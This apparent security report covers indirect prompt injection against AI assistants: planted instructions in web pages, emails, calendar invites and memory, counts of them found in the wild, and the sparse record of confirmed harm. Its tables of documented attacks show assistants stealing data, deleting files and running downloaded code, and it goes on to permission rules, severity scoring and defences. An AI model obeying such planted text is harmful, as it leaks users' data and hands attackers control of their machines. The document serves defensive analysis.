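A clean copy has to date from before the attack, and the agent must not be able to edit it. A nightly backup that replaces the previous one would soon contain the attacker's version, so keeping several dated copies is better. Comparing them also shows which lines changed and roughly when, which may help the user trace the changes to the original message.

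Restoring the assistant isn't enough if it could run commands. McCauley and colleagues found that OpenClaw stored its access keys in an unprotected file, so the owner should cancel them and issue new ones. If the attacker may have installed a program, as Zenity did, reinstalling everything on the computer is safest.

Users of a hosted assistant depend on what the provider shows them. According to Microsoft (2026), most assistants have a settings page where users can view and delete stored memories. Microsoft advises removing unfamiliar entries and clearing the memory after following a suspicious link. It also suggests asking the assistant to explain a doubtful recommendation, but this is a weaker check because the assistant may base its explanation on the same false memory.

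A false but plausible entry in an assistant's memory is hard to recognise months later. Dash and colleagues recommend recording where each memory came from, so that the software can set aside entries from untrusted sources. A user who discovers a malicious email could then find everything the assistant had saved from it.

Recording the source of each memory entry won't prevent every bad one. *Is it my preference?* (2026) describes how a victim's assistant can read a social media post about what the publisher's own user likes and save that as the victim's preference. The post is true and the assistant can identify its publisher, so a check for false claims or a disguised source finds nothing wrong. But if the assistant stores the entry with a link to the post, the victim can see that the preference came from someone else and delete it.

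## What attackers have been seen doing

Nearly all the attacks on assistants described so far were demonstrations that researchers ran on their own accounts or with invented data. These show that the attacks can work, but not that criminals use them. Planted instructions found on real websites or in real emails are evidence of attempted attacks, but they don't show whether any assistant followed the instructions. Confirming harm requires a victim, a loss and a record that connects the loss to the assistant.

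By December 2026, researchers had found thousands of planted instructions in circulation, mostly on web pages and mostly crude, but far fewer confirmed victims.

### Planted instructions on the public web

The most detailed public count of instructions planted in web pages comes from *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026). The researchers processed about half of the October 2025 collection of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, covering 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). Their software searched for 3,963 phrases typical of planted instructions and found 27,860 matches. More than half were something else, such as tutorials or news articles about prompt injection. The researchers confirmed 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages across 285 hosts.

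That is about one page in 124,000. An assistant that opened 100 random pages a day would come across one such page roughly every three and a half years. But assistants don't open pages at random, and the rate was lower on the most popular sites and higher for some subjects, including job listings.

The researchers found another 3,312 instructions through Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines. They searched both engines only for the suspicious phrases, so these cases add variety but can't show how common such instructions are. The table covers all 15,387 instructions.

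| Purpose | Instructions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Spoil the AI's output, for example with random numbers | 8,894 | 58% |
| Stop AI from reusing personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 27% |
| Find out whether a visitor is an AI | 3,096 | 20% |
| Override the AI's task, with no clear aim | 2,632 | 17% |
| Promote a product, website or person | 1,521 | 10% |
| Steal data | 13 | 0.1% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some instructions had several purposes. Many came from website owners trying to keep out software that copies their pages. In the Common Crawl part of the collection, site operators wrote 81% of the instructions, while visitors left 220, or 1.8%, in places such as comments. Planting instructions in a comment, as Brave's researchers did on Reddit to demonstrate an attack on Comet, was therefore rare in this sample, although Common Crawl contains little social media.

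Nine of the 13 attempts to steal data were aimed at the AI's standing instructions and four at other secrets. Their likely targets were mainly customer-support bots. These attempts don't look much like EchoLeak or ShadowLeak, where the attacker wanted the contents of one person's mailbox.

Far fewer than 15,387 people are probably behind the instructions, since 54 wordings account for 95% of the cases and the most common one appears 3,504 times. Many of the instructions are also old. Of the pages for which the researchers found a copy from a year earlier, about two-thirds already contained a planted instruction.

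Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 of the instructions by asking 13 models to summarise the pages containing them, with each page in four formats. The models followed the instructions in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. Small models given plain text followed them most often, in 8% of runs. Plain text removes the formatting that would have shown the model that a passage was hidden from human readers. Models given the page's full code followed fewer instructions, but partly because some pages were too long for them to process. In six runs, the model pointed out the planted instruction but still followed it.

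These rates apply only to summaries, so we can't infer from them what an assistant with tools would have done. The count is a minimum, because a search for known English phrases misses unfamiliar wording and other languages, and can miss instructions that websites show only to AI visitors. Such a search is also more likely to find crude attacks than subtle ones. It would probably have missed the email that got an OpenClaw agent to forward access keys to a supposed team leader, because that email read like ordinary office mail. Outside researchers also can't search private mailboxes, calendars and shared folders, where an attack on a personal assistant would usually arrive.

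### What Google and the security firms report

*AI threats in the wild*, a Google report by Thomas Brunner, Yu-Han Liu and Moni Pande published in April 2026, is based on a search of the same archive. Its most quoted finding is that malicious instructions rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Each monthly snapshot of the archive holds two to three billion pages, but Google doesn't say how many malicious instructions it found in either month, so the rise could have been from 100 to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200.

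Google also doesn't say whether it adjusted for differences in snapshot size. A snapshot with three billion pages should contain 50% more of almost anything than one with two billion. The rise may well be real, but we can't judge the size of the problem from this figure.

Google found pranks, attempts to promote a business, requests that AI systems leave a site alone, and notes asking them to add helpful context to their summaries. It classed attempts to steal data or delete files as malicious. It found few attempts at theft, and the one example its report shows was a website owner's experiment. Google did not see significant numbers of advanced attacks, such as those using methods that security researchers published in 2025. It expects advanced attacks to become more common soon, because assistants are now more valuable targets and AI makes attacks easier to prepare.

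The security firm Forcepoint also searched the web. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, neither Google nor Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, but Forcepoint took identical wording on several sites as a sign of organised tools. Identical wording alone is weak evidence of that. The most widely copied wording in Khodayari and colleagues' collection is only a request for random numbers, and website owners may have copied it from each other.

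In March 2026, Unit 42, the research team of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, wrote in *Fooling AI Agents* that indirect prompt injection is "being actively weaponized", and described twelve cases. They include attempts to make an AI buy running shoes, send $5,000 through PayPal or delete a database. In the most elaborate case, a page advertising military glasses at a fake discount contained 24 planted instructions meant to make an AI ad checker approve the scam. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of such an attack working on an ad checker in actual use.

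Unit 42 reports that 28.6% of the instructions it detected were meant to produce irrelevant output and 14.2% to destroy data, but it doesn't say how many instructions it detected or how many pages it examined. In Khodayari and colleagues' collection, only about 1% of instructions were meant to make an AI run harmful commands. The samples evidently differ a great deal, and outsiders can't work out why without Unit 42's totals. Unit 42 also gives two figures for attempts to get past content checks, 9.5% in the text and 5.5% in a chart. The other shares in the chart fit 9.5% better.

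Two campaigns found by the security firm Zscaler show clearer criminal intent. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a website that posed as documentation for programming software. Hidden text instructed any AI agent working on code to fix an error by buying a $3 licence key, with payment going to the attacker's cryptocurrency wallet. The other campaign copied a cryptocurrency service's website and added hidden text telling agents that the copy was genuine. In both campaigns, the attackers pushed their pages up the search results, which made agents much more likely to find them than a page chosen at random.

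Zscaler tested the sites on its own agent with 26 different models, and four of them made the payment. The payments took place in Zscaler's sandbox, and the article reports no victims. Criminals are also developing tools for such attacks, according to *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026).

### Emails for a person and an assistant

The best evidence that attackers are targeting mail assistants comes from the email security firm Barracuda. On 7 October 2026 it described a phishing campaign aimed at both recipients and their AI assistants. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the sample email looked like internal correspondence and came from a public-sector address, which helped it get past filters that judge a sender's reputation.

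The email contained a password-protected attachment and the password to open it. Opening the attachment would have led to stolen login details or a malware infection. The email also contained hidden instructions that could make the assistant describe it as legitimate or urgent in its summary, so that someone who had overlooked the email would go back and open it.

This attack works even if the assistant can only read mail and write summaries. The attacker gains an endorsement from software the victim trusts. But the attack isn't zero-click, because the victim still has to open the attachment or follow a link.

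Barracuda did not say how many of these emails it had found or how widespread the campaign was, although according to Itdaily's *AI and phishing-as-a-service drive email attacks upward in 2026*, it analysed more than 3.1 billion emails in January 2026 for an annual report. Mascellino does not report that any assistant complied.

Barracuda also described an invoice email with hidden text that told the assistant to add a fake priority task to its summary. The task was to change a supplier's payment details, so that an employee might send money to the attacker. Barracuda presents this as a real-world example, but Mascellino doesn't mention any company that received the email or any payment that resulted.

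Barracuda's *Technique developed to evade traditional spam filters* (July 2026) describes more than a million retail-themed phishing emails with hidden text. The senders used that text to mislead spam filters, including ones based on language models, not to instruct an assistant. But phishers already send hidden text in bulk, so adding instructions for an assistant would take them almost no extra work.

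*AI-enabled email accounts can be an insider threat* (Technology Decisions, 2026) describes a fraudulent $250,000 transfer in a controlled test by Barracuda's own staff. They started from an employee's account that an attacker had supposedly already taken over, then used its AI assistant to work towards the chief executive's account and the transfer. The test showed what an intruder can do with an assistant, but it caused no real loss and needed no planted email to get in.

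Barracuda has a commercial interest in the subject. ITWeb's *Barracuda launches integrated e-mail protection for AI-era protection* (2026), a distributor's announcement of a new Barracuda product, appeared six days before Barracuda described the October campaign. This doesn't make the finding false, and a firm that filters email is well placed to notice such a campaign, but readers can't judge the campaign's size until Barracuda publishes a count.

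### The record of confirmed harm

None of the researchers and companies cited so far identifies anyone who lost data or money through a zero-click attack on a mail, calendar or document assistant in everyday use. For EchoLeak and ReLeak, the researchers and Microsoft knew of no victims. Another security firm, Darktrace, reported in *How email delivered prompt injection attacks can target enterprise AI* (May 2026) that prompt injection had so far affected only a handful of confirmed victims. That count covers every kind of prompt injection, so it may not include anyone who was using a personal assistant.

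The lack of known victims is weak evidence that there are none, because attacks like EchoLeak and ShadowLeak leave little for the user or employer to notice. If someone used a password stolen this way to break in months later, investigators would probably suspect ordinary phishing or malware first.

If only one such theft in 100 ever became public (an invented figure), there would be about an even chance that none of 70 thefts had come to light, and less than a one in 20,000 chance that none of 1,000 had. The lack of public cases is therefore better evidence against a large campaign than against a few dozen thefts from carefully chosen people. This reasoning assumes that each theft has an independent chance of discovery. If a provider kept no useful record of the web requests its assistant made, every theft by that route could stay hidden.

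The firms that publish most of this research sell protection against these attacks, so they have a reason to describe tests and failed attempts in alarming terms and to leave out totals that might look small. They also have a reason to name a real victim, which would be much better publicity than another demonstration. Their failure to do so suggests that confirmed cases are rare or very difficult to prove. Confidentiality may be part of the explanation, since companies that hire investigators after a theft seldom want to be named publicly.

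Microsoft, Google and OpenAI can find victims more easily than any outside firm, but they also have the most to lose by disclosing that they found one.

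## Which permissions separate a nuisance from remote code execution

In early 2026, security firms published two attacks that began with an entry in a Google calendar. In one, Gemini copied details of private meetings into an event that other people might see. In the other, Claude Desktop downloaded and ran a program. Security Boulevard's *Flaw in Anthropic Claude Extensions Can Lead to RCE in Google Calendar* calls the flaws similar, but the results differed because Gemini could create events, whereas Claude could run commands.

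Security specialists commonly use two rules, one from the programmer Simon Willison and one from Meta, to spot dangerous combinations of permissions before an attack.

### Willison's lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against combining three capabilities: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. If an agent has all three, an attacker can plant instructions that make the agent fetch private data and send it out. External communication includes any outbound channel, even an image the assistant displays or a link it offers the user.

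A single tool can supply the whole combination of permissions. GitHub's MCP server could read public reports that anyone can file, read private code and publish proposed changes.

Willison advises removing at least one of the three abilities: reading private data, reading outside text, or sending data out. In the dozens of cases he had collected, vendors usually removed the third, since an assistant that can't read private data or outside text isn't much use. But no vendor can do this for users who connect tools from several companies themselves. Willison also distrusts filters advertised as catching 95% of attacks.

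Newer evidence weakens Willison's claim that an attacker can "easily" trick such an agent. His *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* (2026) reports a test that Anthropic commissioned in July 2026, in which all 720 planted attacks failed against three of its newer models in Claude Code. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) goes further than Willison and calls an agent with the trifecta "unconditionally exploitable", which is too strong. The trifecta determines what an attacker could steal if the model obeys, but not how often the model will obey.

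The trifecta also covers only data theft, as Willison points out. When the AI browser Comet moved a user's files to the trash, nothing left the account. Blue41's *Beyond the lethal trifecta* describes an insurer's agent that reads a claim with hidden instructions and approves a payment to the attacker. The insurer loses money although no confidential data leaks. Blue41, which sells monitoring for agents, adds that planted text could also make an agent repeat costly lookups until a service locks it out.

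The trifecta captures only part of the risk of letting an agent run code. On an ordinary computer, a command tool can read the user's files and contact any server, so it provides both private data and an outbound channel. An agent that only reads web pages and runs commands therefore has the full trifecta, even if nobody has connected it to a mailbox. Willison's rule would correctly flag that agent as a theft risk, but an attacker could also delete everything or install a program.

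*ASTELD* (2026) applies the trifecta to OpenClaw and widens the third condition to include acting on outside services as well as communicating with them. The trifecta then covers installing software and rewriting the agent's memory files, and comes close to Meta's rule.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published on 31 October, applies until research can "reliably detect and refuse prompt injection". Until then, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

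- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

"Change state" means altering something, such as a file, a setting or a bank balance. An agent that needs all three properties must not act without a person's approval or some other reliable check.

Meta illustrates the rule with an imagined mail assistant called Email-Bot, which receives a spam email containing instructions to forward the user's inbox. The developer can prevent this by removing any one of the three properties. Email-Bot could read mail only from trusted senders, work without private data, or send mail only when the recipient is trusted or a person has checked the draft.

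An agent's permissions may also change during a session. For example, it could browse the web without access to private data, then lose its ability to communicate externally before it opens internal systems. Any planted text would still be in the model's input, but the agent would have no way to send the private data out.

Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the rule because it covers harmful actions as well as data theft. He objected to Meta's diagram, which labelled any combination of two properties "safe", because an agent that reads outside text and can change things may do damage without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that property B includes access to any sensitive system, so an agent without it can change only things that don't affect the user's security, as in a tight sandbox. Meta then changed the label to "lower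 risk".

Ayzenberg's reply keeps the rule valid, but applying it then depends on deciding which systems are sensitive. Few people linking their home to Gemini would have considered their windows sensitive.

According to ai-era's *Lethal Bifecta*, Andrew Bullen, head of AI security at the payments company Stripe, told a conference in March 2026 that untrusted content and one sensitive action are enough to cause harm. As a rule of thumb, he counts changes to live systems, broad communications and sending messages as sensitive. This test fits Comet's deletions well, but it might miss the Gemini calendar attack, because creating an event on the user's own calendar looks harmless.

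Every case in the table below breaks the Rule of Two, provided that smart-home devices count as sensitive, but this is easier to see in hindsight. EchoLeak showed that Copilot could communicate externally, whereas in January 2025 a careful administrator would have said that it had only properties A and B because it couldn't send email.

Memory also complicates the rule, because the rule applies to one session at a time. After Zenity's attack on OpenClaw's standing instructions, a later session that handled only the owner's requests would appear to have no untrustworthy input, even though it would start with the attacker's orders. The rule still works if the developer treats saved text as untrustworthy, but none of Meta's examples involves memory.

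### The documented cases

Willison's collection adds three cases from 2026. In one, Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could send email to the user's own inbox without approval. Those emails could contain external images, so opening one could send an attacker download links to the user's OneDrive files. This counts against Meta's suggestion of limiting email to trusted recipients, since the user would be one of them.

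Anthropic's Claude Cowork, an agent for general office work, could contact only approved sites by default. The security firm PromptArmor found that Anthropic's own service was one of those sites and accepted uploads to any customer's account. A planted instruction could therefore make Claude upload the user's files to the attacker's account.

The ordinary Claude chat could open only web addresses that came from the user, a search or a page it had already fetched. The researcher Ayush Paul built a website whose links Claude could follow to spell out what it remembered about the user. Claude revealed the user's name, home city and employer to the site this way. Anthropic fixed this by stopping Claude from following links on fetched pages.

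In the table, a dash means that the attack did not depend on that item.

| Case | Trigger | Private data in reach | Outbound channel | Power to change things | Power to run code | Sandbox | Confirmation step | Worst result shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Ordinary question | Mail, files, chats | Image in reply | – | – | – | None | Private data stolen |
| ReLeak, code flaw | Ordinary question | Mail, files | Program contacts a server | – | On Microsoft's servers | Broken | None | Private data stolen |
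| GeminiJack | Work search | Mail, calendar, documents | Image in reply | – | – | – | None reported | Company data stolen |
| AgentFlayer | User uploads a document | Google Drive | Image in reply | – | – | – | None | Access keys stolen |
| ShadowLeak | Research request | Gmail | Opens a web address | – | – | – | None | Name and address stolen |
| Gemini calendar leak | Question about free time | Calendar | Event others may see | Creates events | – | – | None reported | Private meetings exposed |
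| Gemini home control | Question about the week, then thanks | Calendar | – | Controls home devices | – | – | None at the time | Windows opened, boiler switched on |
| Comet and Google Drive | Request to do tasks found in mail | Gmail, Drive | – | Deletes files | – | – | None | Files moved to trash |
| Comet and local files | Request to accept a meeting | Files on the computer | Opens a web address | – | – | – | None before the theft | Dummy passwords stolen |
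| Comet and 1Password | Request to handle an invitation | Unlocked password vault | Opens a web address | Changes account settings | – | – | None reported | Whole vault exposed |
| Copilot Cowork | Not reported | OneDrive | Image in an email to the user | Emails the user | – | – | None for such emails | Links to files leaked |
| Claude Cowork | Not reported | Files it can see | Upload to an approved service | – | – | Approved sites only | Not reported | Files stolen |
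| Claude chat | Claude reads a web page | Memories of past chats | Follows links | – | – | – | None reported | Name, city and employer stolen |
| OpenClaw and the false team leader | Email arrives | Business mailbox | Sends email | Sends email | – | – | None | Mock access keys stolen |
| OpenClaw contact card | User passes on a contact | User's files | Any command | Any command | On the user's computer | None reported | None reported | Script ran |
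| OpenClaw mail hook | Email arrives | User's files | Any command | Any command | On the user's computer | Off by default | None | Attacker controls the computer |
| Claude Desktop calendar event | Request to handle events | User's files | Any command | Any command | On the user's computer | None | Switched off, according to Anthropic | Downloaded code ran |
| OpenClaw and Telegram | Agent reads a document | Slack, Google, local files | Telegram bot | Edits its own instructions | On the user's computer | None reported | None reported | Lasting remote control |

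An attacker could take over the user's computer when the assistant had permission to run code on it, but not otherwise. Access to private data doesn't predict severity nearly as well, since EchoLeak reached more sensitive data than the contact card attack needed.

### Removing one permission

The next table shows, for each case, whether the attack would have had the same result without one permission. "Documented" means that someone changed the product, or tried another attack, and reported what happened. The other answers are inferences from how the attack worked.

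| Case | Permission removed | Would the result have survived? | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | The image route it used | Not by that route, but ReLeak later stole data by others | Documented |
| ReLeak, code flaw | Running code | Yes, two other ReLeak attacks stole data without it | Documented |
| GeminiJack and AgentFlayer | Displaying outside images | No | Inference |
| ShadowLeak | Opening unapproved web addresses | No | Inference |
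| Gemini calendar leak | Creating events | No | Inference |
| Gemini home control | Acting without approval | Google blocked the original attacks, but a later one got round the approval check | Documented |
| Comet and Google Drive | Deleting without approval | No, if the user read the list | Inference |
| Comet and local files | Opening local files | No, after a second patch | Documented |
| Comet and 1Password | Automatic sign-in, and filling in passwords without asking | No | Zenity's statement |
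| Copilot Cowork | Displaying outside images in its emails | No | Inference |
| Claude Cowork | Uploading to other customers' accounts | No | Inference |
| Claude chat | Following links on fetched pages | No | Documented |
| OpenClaw and the false team leader | Writing to new addresses without approval | No, if the user checked the address | Inference |
| OpenClaw contact card and Claude Desktop | Running commands | No | Inference |
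| OpenClaw mail hook | Loading unapproved plugins | Yes, later emails led to code running without them | Documented |
| OpenClaw and Telegram | Adding chat connections | Possibly, since the agent could still run commands | Inference |

The inferred answers are mostly "no" because each is based only on the published attack. The documented answers are less encouraging because attackers can look for another way to get the same result, and researchers found one in four of the six documented cases.

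As far as anyone has reported, Perplexity's block on local files has held up better, probably because it removed the permission itself instead of one way of using it.

Restricting an assistant to approved sites often leaves an outbound channel open, because an attacker needs to be able to collect data from only one of them. Salesforce's business assistant, Agentforce, could load images only from approved domains, but one domain's registration had expired. Researchers at Noma registered it and received customers' data there. Google's programming tool Antigravity approved a public site where anyone can log incoming requests.

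A confirmation step removes a permission only if the user refuses harmful requests. Willison describes an Anthropic study in which 1,053 paid testers approved a coding agent's actions. Partway through, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of testers refused it. Someone who sees a single unexpected request might be more suspicious than a tester who has been approving commands all session. Even so, the result suggests that a confirmation step only partly removes a permission.

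### One invitation, five setups

Suppose a stranger sends the user a calendar invitation with planted instructions in its description. When the user asks the assistant what is on their calendar this week, the model follows the instructions. The assistant can read the user's calendar, mail and files, and the result depends on what else it can do.

If an assistant can only read and reply in plain text, the worst result is a false or hostile answer. Nassi and colleagues showed Gemini giving abusive replies after reading an invitation. Meta treats misinformation in a reply as a lower-consequence result, which is reasonable on average, but a false answer can still lose a company money. The fake task in Barracuda's invoice email, for example, could have led an employee to pay the attacker.

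If the assistant can also display images from outside servers, the worst result becomes the theft of private data. GeminiJack is the public case, and a calendar invitation was one way to start the attack.

An assistant with permission to send mail can forward private messages, as an OpenClaw agent did after an email from someone posing as a team leader, and can write to other people as the user, as happened in the Enron mailbox test. Both attacks started with an email, so extending them to invitations is an inference, but a model that obeys instructions in an email could plausibly obey them in an invitation too.

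If the assistant uses a signed-in browser, an attacker can at worst take over the user's online accounts. In Zenity's PleaseFix research, an invitation led Comet to expose a whole 1Password vault. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) explains that a login gives little protection here because a valid credential allows access to a system but doesn't establish which actions the user has authorised. According to Willison, OpenAI's Atlas browser has a logged-out mode that removes this permission. The assistant can still search for a flight but can't reach the user's bank.

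The last setup adds a command tool with approvals switched off. The public case is LayerX's test on Claude Desktop, which ended with downloaded code running on the user's computer. A malicious program could read the same files, send them anywhere and keep running after the user had closed the assistant. Blocking images or outgoing email in the assistant would no longer help much, because the program could send data without it.

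The order of the last two setups can change. A command tool in a sandbox with no private files and no network connection gives an attacker very little, but a browser signed in to a company's payroll system could let them redirect every employee's wages.

### Why similar routes scored 10.0 and 3.7

LayerX gave its calendar attack the maximum CVSS score of 10.0. The official record for CVE-2026-24764, the flaw that let Slack channel descriptions into OpenClaw's system prompt, lists a score of 3.7. In both cases, outside text might lead an agent to run code. LayerX demonstrated code execution, but nobody has published a demonstration for the Slack flaw.

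The scores also come from different kinds of source. LayerX's finding has no CVE number, and LayerX scored it itself, according to BeyondMachines' *Claude Desktop Extensions vulnerability exposes users to zero-click RCE*. MITRE's *OpenClaw has Remote Code Execution via System Prompt Injection* (2026) copies the 3.7 from an advisory on GitHub. In the same record, the US cybersecurity agency CISA notes no known exploitation and rates the technical impact as partial.

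LayerX didn't publish the inputs behind its score. But version 3 of the formula gives 10.0 for only one set of answers about the attack, and only if at least two of the three kinds of harm are rated high.

| Input | Claude Desktop, 10.0 | OpenClaw and Slack, 3.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Where the attacker can be | Anywhere on a network | Anywhere on a network |
| Difficulty of the attack | Low | High |
| Account the attacker needs | None | Ordinary account |
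| Action by the victim | None | Required |
| Harm beyond the faulty component ("scope") | Yes | No |
| Loss of confidentiality | At least two of these three are high | Low |
| Unauthorised changes ("integrity") | As above | Low |
| Loss of service ("availability") | As above | None |

Some of these differences are real. A stranger can send an invitation without an account on the victim's systems, but can edit a channel description only with a Slack account that has the right permissions. It is harder to justify scoring the attacks differently on whether the victim has to act, because LayerX's user also had to ask Claude to deal with the calendar. If that request counts as an action, the calendar attack scores 9.6. If the harm also stays within the faulty component, it scores 8.8.

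Ratings for harm explain more of the gap. Suppose an OpenClaw user has switched on the command tool and an attacker can take over the computer. Rating all three harms as high, and changing nothing else, raises the Slack flaw's score from 3.7 to 7.1, more than half the distance to 10.0. This increase depends on which tools the user has enabled.

The CVSS base score isn't designed to reflect how severity varies with an assistant's permissions. According to the official specification, published by FIRST, it represents qualities that are "constant over time and across user environments". A memory error in a program is usually the same on every computer, but a planted instruction may cause a bad summary on one computer and a takeover on another that runs the same version of the assistant. Organisations can adjust the base score for their own circumstances, but each must do this itself, and the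 OpenClaw record gives only the base score.

LayerX's score also depends on whether permission prompts count as a security feature. Under the CVSS 3.1 *User guide*, scorers assume the configuration that the attack needs, provided it is reasonable, and switching off a security feature is not reasonable. Anthropic's defence of Claude Desktop implies that the prompts are a security feature, in which case LayerX has no basis in the guide for scoring an installation without them. The score would be justified if switching them off is an ordinary choice that the product offers.

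LayerX used versions 3.0 and 4.0 of CVSS, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Version 3.0 counted an attack as more difficult if it required particular settings. Rating the difficulty as high for that reason would have given a score of 9.0.

CVSS 4.0 suits assistants somewhat better. Tenable's *CVSSv4 is coming* explains that the new version divides the victim's action into active steps, such as disabling a security feature, and passive ones, such as a routine login. Finite State's *All you need is exploit maturity* describes passive activity as something that even a savvy user couldn't spot and avoid. An ordinary question to an assistant fits that description well. Version 4.0 also drops the scope input, which required scorers to decide whether the faulty component was the model, the app or the whole computer.

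A fixed CVSS 4.0 score for a file of add-on instructions still doesn't capture the danger of what those instructions would lead an agent to do. *SkillVetBench* (2026) used version 4.0 to score flaws in such add-ons. Prompt injection averaged 3.57 and data exposure only 1.84, although the study's language-model judge found the data-exposure add-ons suspicious. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) used version 3.1 and gave a score of 7.5 to a prompt injection attack on a system that makes clinical recommendations.

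CVSS still works for some attacks on assistants. Intigriti's *Rethinking CVSS scoring systems amidst AI safety and security* gives an example in which planted text tricks a shop's chatbot into revealing another customer's order, which is an ordinary loss of confidentiality. Intigriti says harmful or misleading answers don't fit the scale, so the worst result of an attack on a read-only assistant may have no meaningful score.

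The security organisation OWASP has proposed a system for agents called AIVSS. Version 0.8, from March 2026, starts with a CVSS base score and adds points for ten factors, including how freely the agent acts and which tools it can call. Spektion's *AI Security* gives the formula:

AIVSS = (*B* + (10 − *B*) × *F*/10 × *T*) × *M*

*B* is the base score, and *F* is the sum of the ten factors. *T* is 1 if attackers have used the flaw, 0.97 if someone has demonstrated it, and 0.5 otherwise. *M* ranges from 1 for weak protection to 0.67 for strong protection.

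This example uses the OpenClaw flaw's CVSS base score of 3.7, although AIVSS uses CVSS 4.0, and assumes no demonstrated attack and weak protection. If the AIVSS factors add up to 2 for an agent that only searches messages and 8 for one that runs commands (invented values), the AIVSS scores are 4.3 and 6.2. The formula therefore gives different scores to two installations with the same CVSS base score.

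But the ten factors can only add points, and a base score of 10.0 leaves no room for more. LayerX's attack would therefore get the same score however few tools an agent had, unless the scorer also credited the agent with better protection.

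## Defences that limit what a planted instruction can do

Some defences make a model less likely to obey a planted instruction. Others limit the damage if it does obey. An attacker who keeps trying may find wording that defeats the first kind, but an assistant with no tool for sending email can't send it, however the instruction is worded.

Researchers often compare defences on AgentDojo, which has 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings: an office suite, a bank, a travel service and Slack. It plants instructions in the data that tools return, then checks whether the assistant did the user's task and whether it did the attacker's.

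### Making the model less likely to obey

Developers can train a model to give less weight to instructions in outside text. This adds no steps for the user and is probably the main reason newer models obey fewer planted instructions. But training doesn't guarantee that a model will ignore them, and a model trained to resist one kind of attack may still misjudge others.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian compared SecAlign-70B, Meta's injection-resistant model, with Llama 3.3 70B, the model it was built from. The user asked only for something like a summary, but an email claimed that the assistant already had permission to reply. Llama wrongly sent a reply in 54% of cases and SecAlign in 88%. Neither model sent anything in response to 4,300 planted emails from a public contest, but SecAlign warned the user about only 55% of them, compared with 90% for Llama. One model is too few to show whether such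 training usually backfires, but a good score on familiar attacks is evidently weak evidence that a model respects the limits the user set.

A developer can also put markers around outside text, repeat the user's request after it, or add a separate filter that rejects suspicious text.

*Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (Yu, Cheng and Liu, January 2026) tested a defence that filters what tools return to the assistant. Tools often return more data than the assistant needs. If it looks up a colleague's email address, for example, it may receive the whole contact record, including a comments field that could hold a planted instruction. Before each tool call, the model states what data it expects, in what format and within what limits. A date has to look like a date, and an age has to be between 0 and 120. The model then extracts only that data from the result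 and discards the rest.

Extraction doesn't help much when the user wants a summary, because the assistant needs the full text of the email. The method therefore also checks whether the model tries to use a tool when shown the text. If it does, the software either rejects the text or has the model remove the passage responsible.

Yu and colleagues tested three open models on AgentDojo. The table gives the results for two of them, with attack rates for the strongest of the three attacks.

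| Defence | gpt-oss-120b: tasks completed without an attack | gpt-oss-120b: attack success rate | Qwen3-32B: tasks completed without an attack | Qwen3-32B: attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 26% | 84% | 30% |
| Markers around outside text | 70% | 23% | 80% | 25% |
| Repeating the user's request | 69% | 15% | 77% | 17% |
| Filter (DeBERTa Detector) | 39% | 4.1% | 37% | 6.3% |
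| Turning off tools the task doesn't need | 65% | 5.7% | 72% | 7.9% |
| Extracting data, then checking for tool use | 48% | 0.5% | 45% | 0.1% |

The new method stopped almost every attack, but Qwen3-32B completed only 45% of its tasks, down from 84%. One reason is that the check sometimes mistook ordinary data for an attack and removed something the assistant needed. The method also doesn't cover attacks that only change a detail. For example, when the user asks the assistant to pay a doctor, a planted text can supply a false payment address. The method misses the false address because it has the right format and the assistant uses only the tool it was supposed to use.

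All three attacks were fixed texts from the benchmark, so the result may look better than it is. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested ten other defences on five models, using a program that revised its planted text based only on whether each attempt had worked. A filter called PIGuard stopped all the fixed attacks on GPT-4o-mini but let 28% of the revised ones succeed. Of the five defences that kept the success rate of fixed attacks near zero on that model, only Progent, which restricts the agent's tool calls, did the same against revised attacks. Across the wider comparison, most defences either remained insecure or made the assistant much less useful.

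Attacks also succeeded far more often when the user left the choice of action to the text, as in "do what this email asks", than when the request named an action. Users can therefore partly protect themselves by asking for something specific. This would probably have helped the Claude Desktop user who told the assistant to "take care of" calendar events, but it would have done little against EchoLeak, which worked when users asked ordinary questions.

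### Taking abilities away

An administrator or developer can remove an ability from the software around the model, so that the assistant can't use it, whatever the model outputs. Each such limit protects against only part of the danger.

| Defence | What it guarantees, if the software works | Cost in usefulness | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer connectors | The assistant can't use the disconnected accounts | The user has to look things up there | Everything in the accounts that remain |
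| Read-only access | The assistant can't send, delete or change anything through that connector | The user has to carry out the actions | False summaries, and theft through the reply or another tool |
| Blocked outbound channels | Data can't leave by the blocked routes | No outside images, fewer live web pages | Routes nobody has noticed, and harm inside the account |
| Sandbox | Programs reach only the permitted files and networks | The assistant can't work on the rest of the computer | Anything inside the sandbox, and faults in its isolation |
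| Separate session for outside mail | A stranger's text can't directly use the main session's tools | Less background for each answer, and more model calls | Text passed from one session to the other |

How much these limits reduce an assistant's usefulness depends on its job. An assistant that writes a morning summary needs only access to mail, so removing its other tools loses almost nothing. An assistant that arranges meetings with strangers has to read their mail and write back, which leaves little to remove. The user can still limit what else it can read, or whom it may write to without asking.

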